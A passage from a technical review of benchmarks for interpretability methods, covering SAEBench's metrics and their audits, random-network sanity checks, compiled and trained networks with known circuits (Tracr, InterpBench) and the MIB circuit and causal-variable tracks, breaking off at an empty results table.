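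An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would fail every cause test and pass nearly every isolation test. The useful part of the scale therefore starts there rather than at 0. The mask also learns from 7,000 labelled examples, so a good score shows that a supervised search can find the right latents in the dictionary, but not that a researcher would find them by browsing.

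Karvonen and colleagues developed SCR and TPP because changing a few latents can alter a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many more. Removing the concept completely is harder because it requires finding all the latents that carry it.

SCR starts by training a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The benchmark then uses a separate gender probe to find the latents most closely associated with gender, and sets a fixed number of them to zero. Finally, it tests the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is the gain in accuracy from zeroing the latents, divided by the gain from training on unbiased data instead. If the biased classifier gets 65% right, zeroing the latents raises this to 77%, and a classifier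 trained on unbiased data gets 95%, the score is 12 / 30, or 0.4.

TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It then zeroes the latents that contribute most to the dentist probe and measures how far the accuracy of all five probes falls. If the dentist probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score for dentists is the difference, 0.25. TPP repeats this for the other classes and averages the scores. An SAE that mixes the professions together would score close to zero, because zeroing the latents for one profession would lower the accuracy of all the probes by similar amounts.

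Unlearning is the metric that most resembles a safety task. It measures whether an SAE can be used to make a model forget the answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, taken from a test called WMDP. The benchmark selects 10 or 20 latents that are often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely active on Wikipedia articles, and forces them to large negative values whenever they become active. It tries 16 settings and discards those at which the model gets more than about 1% of questions wrong on unrelated subjects such as American history and geography. It then reports the lowest biology accuracy among the remaining settings.

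Unlearning is a task a developer might want to do before releasing a model, unlike finding the latent for words that start with S. But the SAEBench metric tests a modest version of it. Gemma-2-2B knows too little to do well on most existing unlearning tests, so the metric depends on a single set of questions. The metric also checks only whether the model picks the right option, whereas someone misusing a model would try to recover the removed knowledge.

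### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained and released more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They used three dictionary sizes and six target sparsity levels, with an L0 between 20 and 640. Half of the training runs used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and half used a layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order, which was not guaranteed in earlier comparisons between published SAEs.

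Their main result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a nested set of dictionaries. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the small one, and so on. The small group has too few latents to cover specific concepts such as the word "short", so it has to cover general ones such as "starts with S". This nesting makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But at the usual levels of sparsity they led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. In their online summary, Karvonen and colleagues are slightly more cautious and call them "near best" on sparse probing.

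This result is good evidence against choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone, especially since Matryoshka led by about 30–40% on absorption and SCR, which is too much to dismiss as measurement error.

The finding has several limits, however. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others. Their advantage on SCR did not appear at all on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small has only a weak grasp of concepts such as professions, so there is little for an SAE to separate. That may be right, but the result still comes from one model with about two billion parameters, which is not enough to assume that it holds for models a hundred times larger. The five metrics also leave out unlearning, the one metric that resembles a safety task. On unlearning, even the basic design, which did worst on reconstruction, performed about as well as its successors,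 although a single noisy set of questions might not have revealed a small improvement.

When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but disentanglement got worse for most. Absorption increased for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also did worse on SCR, while Matryoshka generally improved. Disentanglement probably worsened because a larger dictionary splits general concepts into narrower ones. A small SAE may have one latent for gender, while a large one may have dozens, for pronouns, first names, job titles and so on, so zeroing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place.

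A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by zeroing up to 500 latents, and most designs without a nested structure still did worse at the larger size. However, they trained SAEs of every size on the same amount of data, which could put the larger ones at a disadvantage if they need more.

The sparsity results also show no single best SAE. Having fewer active latents often makes each one easier to label, while having more improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores are often best somewhere in between. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but someone who only wanted to edit facts could reasonably go much higher. TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400 but SCR scores were not, which is odd because both metrics zero a few latents and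 measure the effect on a classifier. If they measure the same ability, their rankings of SAEs should be more similar.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The metrics that rely on labelled concepts cover only a few professions, products, languages and letters, so they test a small fraction of each SAE's latents. Sparse probing scores are noisy and fall in a narrow range, so it is hard to tell designs apart. There is also no meaningful total score, so users have to decide which metrics matter for their purpose, and the benchmark provides no evidence to guide that choice.

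The SAEBench paper also acknowledges that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, and refers the reader to an appendix for details. The appendix doesn't list those tasks, but it does report that a supervised method, which learns its own directions for each fact, scored 0.87 on RAVEL. SAEs typically score a little above 0.7. This result doesn't show how SAEs compare with alternatives on the rest of the suite. SAEBench is a tool for choosing between SAEs, and someone who is unsure whether to use one at all needs a comparison with other methods.

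### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A good score is informative only if a bad SAE, or an SAE trained on a model with nothing in it to find, would score worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on normal Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of them with random weights. One version randomised all the weights, another kept the original table that turns each token into a vector and randomised the rest, and the third used the models' own starting weights from before training.

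Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE by having a language model write a label and then use it to judge whether marked words were the ones that activate the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. The labels then scored barely better than chance.

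The noise control helps explain the result. Even a random network gives similar activations to different occurrences of the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active only on "store". A language model will label that latent correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network has computed. Heap and colleagues confirmed that latents from random networks tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. A simple measure of this range therefore distinguished the trained networks from the random ones, which the standard scores often failed to do.

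Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score cannot show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Scores for trained and random networks also overlapped less in small models, where random networks scored relatively low. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover.

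Some SAEBench metrics did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal and a random copy of Pythia-1B. The SAEs from the normal model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability, and they scored lower on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since they designed the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, and probes on a random network are already less accurate. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to the metrics that favoured the normal model. Still, these results suggest that tests with labelled concepts are harder to pass by accident than tests of whether a latent has a readable label.

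*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on that too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the dictionary's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

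The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. They also captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these metrics do not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They argue that some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a labelled concept by chance, and that a single matching latent is enough for sparse probing.

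However, "soft-frozen" is not the same as random, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (the rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction that turns this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn a great deal under this rule, and it isn't surprising that they did well.

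The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their results are less uniform. They captured only about 60% of the variation in activations. On RAVEL they scored between 0.57 and 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAEs, which is a large difference if an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. These metrics can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a severely constrained one.

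Sparse probing is the exception. An SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE at equal sparsity, and even a random encoder scored 0.65. Karvonen and colleagues also got 0.65 on the same layer of the same model from raw entries of the activation, without an SAE. These results seriously weaken sparse probing as evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. They do less to weaken the view that SAEs help to detect concepts, because an encoder trained on a random dictionary may still learn when to activate each latent.

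Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They propose that anyone introducing a new design should report how far it beats the frozen versions. Adding this comparison to SAEBench would take little work and would give each metric a baseline, which most now lack. The case for it is stronger because good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found the right features, even on artificial data where those features were known. Three of four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in that data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

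### An audit from inside

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, has since published the most thorough criticism of it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), he calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs but recommends that people stop using two of its eight metrics. He excluded absorption, which he helped to develop, from his assessment on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality. He also excluded unlearning, the metric closest to a safety task, because it needs a different kind of model from the other tests.

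Chanin began by scoring the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, which determines, among other things, which examples the benchmark samples. Karvonen and colleagues had required every metric to be reproducible, but fixing the seed makes a score repeatable without showing how much it depends on the seed chosen. On TPP with 50 latents zeroed, the SAE scored 0.094 on average. Chanin calculates that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high. RAVEL's overall score varied far less between seeds, and a difference of 0.004 would be enough.

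For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, and Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between trained and soft-frozen SAEs. Soft-frozen SAEs may be nearly as good as trained ones, but this comparison suggests that the test may instead be too insensitive to show how much worse they are. The comparison is not exact, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs.

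Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents zeroed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, although one would expect longer training to improve an SAE on average. Even with only 10 zeroed, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

He also trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. This is closer to how researchers use a benchmark, since most new SAEs are small changes to old ones. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined could distinguish the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent and half of the standard settings of SCR and TPP, a different version came first with each seed. The average correlation between the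 metrics' rankings was 0.44 across very different SAEs but only 0.08 across these similar ones.

The old reconstruction scores are precise but don't measure the right thing. Many of the scores that Karvonen and colleagues added come closer, but they are too noisy for fine comparisons. This also affects SAEBench's main result, because SCR, TPP and sparse probing with one latent, three of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led, now look weak. The lead on absorption is the best supported, since it was large and the nested design gives a clear reason for it. That is a real improvement, but it fixes one known defect, which is weak grounds for calling Matryoshka SAEs better in general.

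The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that the maintainers added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully. With one latent, the smallest difference it could detect was 0.004, almost nine times smaller than with the original. Chanin takes this as a model for repairing the other metrics, mostly by using more data. That would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't answer Korznikov and colleagues' objection that a random dictionary can also pass this kind of test.

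Other researchers have proposed separate benchmarks. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses a contrastive test to measure how interpretable SAEs are, and SynthSAEBench, which Chanin used for his artificial data, scores SAEs against features that its designers built into the data. Neither appears to have displaced SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench's sparse probing and RAVEL tests in their study, and chose two SAE designs partly because they had scored well on it. Together with Chanin's description of SAEBench as the standard, this suggests that SAE researchers take its scores seriously, although it is unclear what share of new SAE papers report them.

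The more they do, the more the noise matters, because new SAEs are very cheap to train. In the discussion under his team's announcement, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each at a different sparsity, would cost about $1 in computing and was enough to test a new idea. He thought improving SAEs might be a good early job for automated AI research, since a system could make a change, train, evaluate and get a score. Suppose a researcher or such a system spends roughly $40 on training to test 40 changes that make no difference. About one would still look like an improvement, even with Chanin's thresholds, which allow a false alarm in either direction in 5% of comparisons.

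## Models built to contain a known answer

SAEBench scores an SAE without knowing which features the model uses. Open Philanthropy asked in 2025 for networks with known algorithms, which avoid this problem. A method's answer can easily be checked against the known algorithm, but the result is useful only if the built network resembles those produced by ordinary training.

### Compiling a program into weights

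*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations change the information at a single position, as an MLP does, and others move information between positions, as an attention head does.

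The Tracr paper's running example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Then, at each position, it averages the marks up to and including that position. Tracr turns the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head. Each activation in the finished network has 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

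Compiled networks make a poor test of interpretability methods because they are too unlike ordinary networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that its features never overlap, whereas features in ordinary networks probably do. Lindner and colleagues had tried compressing the activations into fewer dimensions so that features had to share space, but components that did nothing before compression still did nothing afterwards.

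### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues kept the programs but used training to set the weights. They gave the new network spare attention heads and assigned each step of the program to one component. For frac_prevs, the first layer's MLP has to do the marking, and a randomly chosen head in the second layer has to do the averaging.

Training then penalises the network for three things. The first is giving the wrong output, and the second is failing to respond to activation patching as the program would. Suppose the program runs on "xacx", but someone replaces its marks with those from "acxa", which are 0, 0, 1, 0. The program's last output then changes from 1/2 to 1/4. The experimenters make the same replacement in the network's first MLP, and training penalises any last output other than 1/4. A network that computed the marks elsewhere would still output 1/2.

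The third penalty, which Gupta and colleagues added themselves, applies when patching a component with no assigned step changes the output. Without it, these components still influenced the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole circuit.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Eighty-five run compiled programs, and one runs a simplified version of the Mary circuit. The paper acknowledges grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund.

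Its answer key is not perfect. Only the components in the circuit mattered when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, but other components also mattered when they used zeros instead. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders reviewed the tasks in the first public release and found that some did not work as intended and others only required memorisation.

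### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, and a method returns 25 connections, 15 of them correct. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. If the method returned more connections, recall could rise but precision would probably fall, so both numbers depend on how many connections it returns.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the method's whole ranking of connections instead. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one should average 0.5.

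A method can have a good AUROC but poor precision when true connections are rare. In the example above, a score of 0.81 would mean that the average true connection ranks below about 186 of the 980 false ones (19%). Someone reading down the list would see many false connections before finding most of the circuit.

Mueller and colleagues added their Mary-task network to MIB because nobody knows the best or worst faithfulness score that a method could get on an ordinary model. Several of the methods they tested use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. The preprint by Mueller and colleagues includes these scores:

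| Method | How it ranks connections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, on activations | Estimates the effect of patching from gradients at several points between two activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations | Estimates the effect from a single gradient | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which connections the network can do without | 0.74 |
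| Attribution patching, with activations from another sentence | Estimates the effect from a single gradient | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | Compares the vectors that components write and read, without altering anything | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | Assigns scores by chance | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | Patches each connection separately and measures the effect | 0.28 |

The result for exact patching in the bottom row is surprising. Exact patching measures the quantity that attribution patching only estimates, so it should do at least as well, and it did have the best faithfulness score for the Mary task on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several change together.

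Neither reason fully explains a score of 0.28. Having too few examples would make the ranking noisier and pull the score towards 0.5, but exact patching ranked a false connection above a true one 72% of the time. Reversing its ranking would have given a score of 0.72, almost the same as attribution patching with the same kind of replacement. So exact patching seems to have picked up real information about the circuit but ranked the connections in the wrong order. This could happen if some true connections push against the right answer, since their negative scores would put them at the bottom of the list. But attribution patching should have the same difficulty, so a mistake in the scoring is also possible.

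InterpBench's results make it even harder to say which method is best. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 networks, and ACDC did best. It also patches connections but removes them cumulatively, so each test takes earlier removals into account. This fits Mueller and colleagues' point about connections acting together. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain attribution patching, which came close to the top in MIB, did badly. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the very small gradients in their networks, which may be a side effect of training them until they passed every patching test.

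MIB's scores come from a single small network, and even the random ranking missed its expected 0.5 by 0.06, so a gap such as 0.81 against 0.78 is no reason to prefer one method. InterpBench's larger set of networks supports firmer conclusions. For example, it found a clear difference between ACDC and an older method, subnetwork probing, which earlier tests based mostly on circuits found by hand had not.

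### Using known circuits to test faithfulness

Known circuits can also be used to check the faithfulness scores that researchers rely on when the true circuit is unknown. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made same-sized variants of the known circuits in ten InterpBench networks by removing some parts and adding others. They scored each variant's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the intact network. Separately, they measured how often each variant gave the same answer as the intact network on new inputs.

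The two measures sometimes disagreed. When the replacement activations came from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, altered circuits scored higher than the known circuit in 72% of comparisons on one task. Those altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit did.

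Geng and colleagues blame the test's practice of replacing everything outside a circuit. This also changes the inputs the circuit receives, so a circuit can score well because it works on unusual inputs. They reversed 96 of 100 selected errors by restoring selected signals from the intact network.

The results with zeros need some caution because InterpBench's circuits were already known not to hold fully under zeroing, and Geng and colleagues measured agreement with the network's answers by substituting activations from other inputs. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between these two kinds of replacement. The results without zeros are a fairer test of faithfulness, and they suggest that it is usually higher for the better circuit but can't be trusted to separate circuits of similar quality.

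### Known features for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench is of little use for testing SAEs, because each network runs one small algorithm and has too few features to fill an SAE's dictionary. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and several co-authors instead used models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine what is on the board, so a script can label facts such as "there is a knight on f3" and check whether any latent tracks them. These labels are correct for the game, but the network may not represent the game in the same terms. An Othello model might represent "my pieces" and "your pieces" instead of black and white, and an SAE that found those features would be right even if it failed a test for colours.

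Researchers can also generate activations artificially, without a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that earlier artificial data was too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features, each a random direction. Some features are more general versions of others, some tend to occur together, and there are more features than dimensions.

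The benchmark scores an SAE in two ways. The first pairs each latent's direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages their similarity. The second checks whether latents are active when their matching features are present. An SAE could do well on the first and badly on the second, for example if a latent had the right direction for a feature but was often inactive when that feature was present.

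Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better latents, as researchers had already seen with language models. The Matching Pursuit SAE, for example, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, that improvement would have looked like progress.

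Korznikov and colleagues had set an easier task with their artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them present at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Real users never know these numbers. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) still did badly, while the fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all the features in one version of the data. Matryoshka's poor result does not show that SAEBench was wrong to rank it first overall, because its nested design is meant for data with general and specific concepts, and these features were random directions.

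### Do built networks flatter the methods?

Open Philanthropy's objection to giving each step its own component matters most for circuit methods, which rank components and the connections between them. If the real computation is spread over half of one head and a third of an MLP, no ranking of whole components will describe it properly, and testing on InterpBench would not reveal the problem. The artificial data for SAEs has a similar bias because it consists of sums of a few directions, and SAEs are built on the assumption that activations do too.

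This bias makes a pass less informative than a failure. If an SAE can't find features in data designed to suit it, the failure is hard to blame on the data. Gupta and colleagues argue similarly that circuit methods which fail on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim is too strong, because training a network to contain a circuit can give it unusual properties. If one of these is very small gradients, a gradient method could fail on InterpBench but work well elsewhere.

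Open Philanthropy's remedies included training a network on many algorithms at once. Gupta and colleagues had already proposed this as future work, and Anders tried it in the summer of 2024, before the request existed. He designed four small tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. He trained networks to do several of them, with a token at the start of each input indicating which task applied. The circuits had to share MLPs, but he did not specify which neurons each circuit should use.

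Anders also changed the training to address a weakness in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues patched one spare component at a time, so two spare heads could in principle learn to compensate for each other, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. He patched random groups of spare components together, which makes this harder.

He ran out of time to check whether any neurons served several tasks or to train SAEs on the networks. His work therefore showed that networks can be trained to hold several known circuits, but not that such networks make a good test. The later benchmarks don't provide this test either. The InterpBench networks that Geng and colleagues used still run one algorithm each, and SynthSAEBench has thousands of features but no algorithm.

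The other remedy, leaving more of the structure to the model, is harder because the restrictions make the answer known. Anders gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, which could add two of them and then the third, or all three at once, with identical outputs. If training doesn't force the network to use one of these methods, the builder no longer knows which one it uses.

InterpBench's version of the Mary circuit is a compromise. It assigns each step to a whole layer and lets training determine how the work is divided among that layer's heads. But leaving more to training also makes a bad result harder to interpret. Anders worried that if an SAE failed to find the expected features in his networks, he would not know whether the SAE had missed them or the networks had never learned them.

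## MIB and the measurement of causal claims

The correct circuit is known only in networks built to contain it, so Mueller and colleagues used interventions to compare explanations of ordinary language models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers more tasks and models than earlier papers on finding circuits, most of which used one or two of each. The version published in July 2025 acknowledges Open Philanthropy grants to four authors, including Bau, Belinkov and Geiger. This shows that the funder did support MIB, which could not be established from its grant descriptions alone.

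MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections that carry out a whole task. In the causal variable track, it must find where a model holds one intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in a sum. The tasks are the Mary sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, grade-school science questions from the ARC test, and multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The causal variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

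The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues mostly paired each model with tasks it could do, because there is little point in explaining how a model does a task it fails. GPT-2 small, for example, got none of the additions right. They also left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic circuits because those models split numbers into separate digits. The circuit track therefore has eleven model-task pairs.

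Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement activations for patching. In the circuit track, the counterfactual for the Mary sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which should end with "John". Because the pairs are fixed, every method is tested in the same experiment. The official score for the Mary task comes from private examples, whose names and objects don't occur in the public data. Researchers upload their circuits or their code for locating a variable, and the results appear on the public leaderboard for the relevant track.

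### From one circuit to a score for a method

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the Mary sentence, MIB takes the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the model's preference, m. To test a circuit, it keeps the circuit's own activations and replaces everything else with activations from the counterfactual sentence, which push the model towards "John". Faithfulness is then

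f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the preference with only the circuit intact, m(N) is the preference of the whole model, and m(∅) is the preference when the replacement covers the circuit too. Suppose the whole model prefers "Mary" by 3, full replacement makes it prefer "John" by 3, and the circuit alone gives "Mary" a lead of 1.5. Faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.75.

A method could look better simply because its developer chose a more generous cut-off for what belongs in the circuit. MIB therefore takes circuits of nine sizes from each method, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and adds the whole model as a tenth. It plots faithfulness against size, k, and computes two areas:

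CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

With only ten points, MIB approximates the areas by the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring values and multiplies the average by the gap between the corresponding sizes. In a simpler case with three sizes, 0, 0.5 and 1, and faithfulness values of 0, 0.8 and 1, CPR is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.65. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, so CMD is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35. If the middle faithfulness value rises to 1.2, CPR rises to 0.85, but CMD stays at 0.35 because 1.2 is as far from 1 as 0.8 is.

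A faithfulness of 1.2 means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that push towards "John". CPR rewards this, so it suits someone who wants to find the parts of a model that make it good at a task. CMD penalises it, so it suits someone who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes, as an auditor usually would. For CPR, MIB builds circuits from the connections with the highest scores. For CMD, it uses those with the largest scores, positive or negative, so that a connection that strongly favours the wrong name can also be included.

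Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half of each comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and only a hundredth comes from circuits with less than 1%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 on CPR. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 50% would get the same score, because the last point is always the whole model and the trapezoidal rule draws a straight line up to it. By the same arithmetic, if one method's circuits jumped from useless to perfect at 1% of the connections and another's at 5%, their CMD scores would differ by less than 0.03, although a person would find the smaller circuit far easier to study.

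### Which methods found the best circuits

The input version of attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. It blends the token vectors of the original and counterfactual sentences in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages the resulting gradients. Across the eleven pairs of model and task, its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. Its worst result was for Llama-3.1 on the harder ARC questions.

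The benefit of integrated gradients depends on the measure. On CPR, attribution patching with integrated gradients beat plain attribution patching for all eleven pairs. On CMD, it did better on four pairs, worse on three and the same on four, and the averages were almost the same, at 0.068 and 0.075. The gap was wider on the private test set, at 0.068 and 0.092. Researchers who want circuits that perform well have a clear reason to use integrated gradients, but the case is weaker for those who want to reproduce the model's behaviour.

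A circuit can also get a high CPR score while behaving very differently from the model. For Gemma-2 on the Mary task, the best method scored 3.20, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, moved the preference towards the right name about three times as far as the whole model did. Those circuits may contain the components that help most, but they don't describe how Gemma-2 normally behaves.

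Methods did better when their procedure resembled the test. Patching with activations from counterfactual inputs produced better circuits than patching with averages or learned constants, which Mueller and colleagues say they expected because the benchmark also patches with counterfactual inputs. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains for circuits that preserve the model's output, came close to the top on CMD for the Mary task but was less competitive on CPR. Methods that choose whole components usually did badly, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

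Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes ranks a damaged circuit above a better one, and both measures share this weakness. Averaging over ten circuit sizes may smooth out some of these errors. It won't remove them if they come from replacing everything outside the circuit, because MIB does that at every size except the last.

### Swapping the carried 1

In the causal variable track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer and writes it as a small program, called a causal model. For addition, the program adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 or 0, then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits make 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0.

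An interchange intervention runs the program on 17 + 25 but gives the carry the value it has for 30 + 47. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0, so the program outputs 32. To do the same in the language model, the experimenter runs it on both sums and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. If the model answers 32, the result supports the claim. If it still answers 42, the swap missed the carry, and if it answers 77, the swap brought over the whole of the second sum.

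For most tasks, the score is the percentage of such swaps after which the language model and the program give the same answer. MIB leaves out examples that the model gets wrong before any swap. As with RAVEL, a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean that an intervention worked. On addition, an intervention that did nothing would score about 25%. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the right answer doesn't change. The remaining pairs, which aren't random, always require a change.

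The multiple-choice tasks test whether a method can separate the position of the right option from its letter, which normally go together. The causal model first finds the position and then looks up the letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D and the right answer is D, in fourth place. The counterfactual labels its options E, Z, F and L, and the right answer is F, in third place. Putting the counterfactual's position into the original run should make the model answer C, the letter in third place in the original question. Putting in the counterfactual's letter should make it answer F. A method that moves both together will fail at least one of these tests.

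### DAS against neurons and SAE latents

The methods differ in how they divide up an activation before the swap. The simplest baseline replaces the whole activation. Another learns a mask that selects which entries of the activation vector, or neurons, to swap. A third does the same with the latents of published SAEs. Training adjusts only the mask, not the neurons or latents, so that the language model gives the program's answers after a swap.

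Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the units too. It starts with random directions at right angles to one another, as many as the researcher chooses, and adjusts them until swapping the activation along those directions produces the program's answers. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the learned directions, h the activation from the original input and h′ the one from the counterfactual, the new activation is

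h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

DAS leaves everything at right angles to its learned directions unchanged. Mueller and colleagues gave it 16 directions for the carry and, for the answer letter, half as many directions as the activation has entries. Both DAS and the masks learn from the causal model, but DAS can place its directions anywhere instead of selecting from a fixed list, as the masks must.

The scores below are from the published paper. Each is an average over layers, with the score at the best layer in brackets.

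| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
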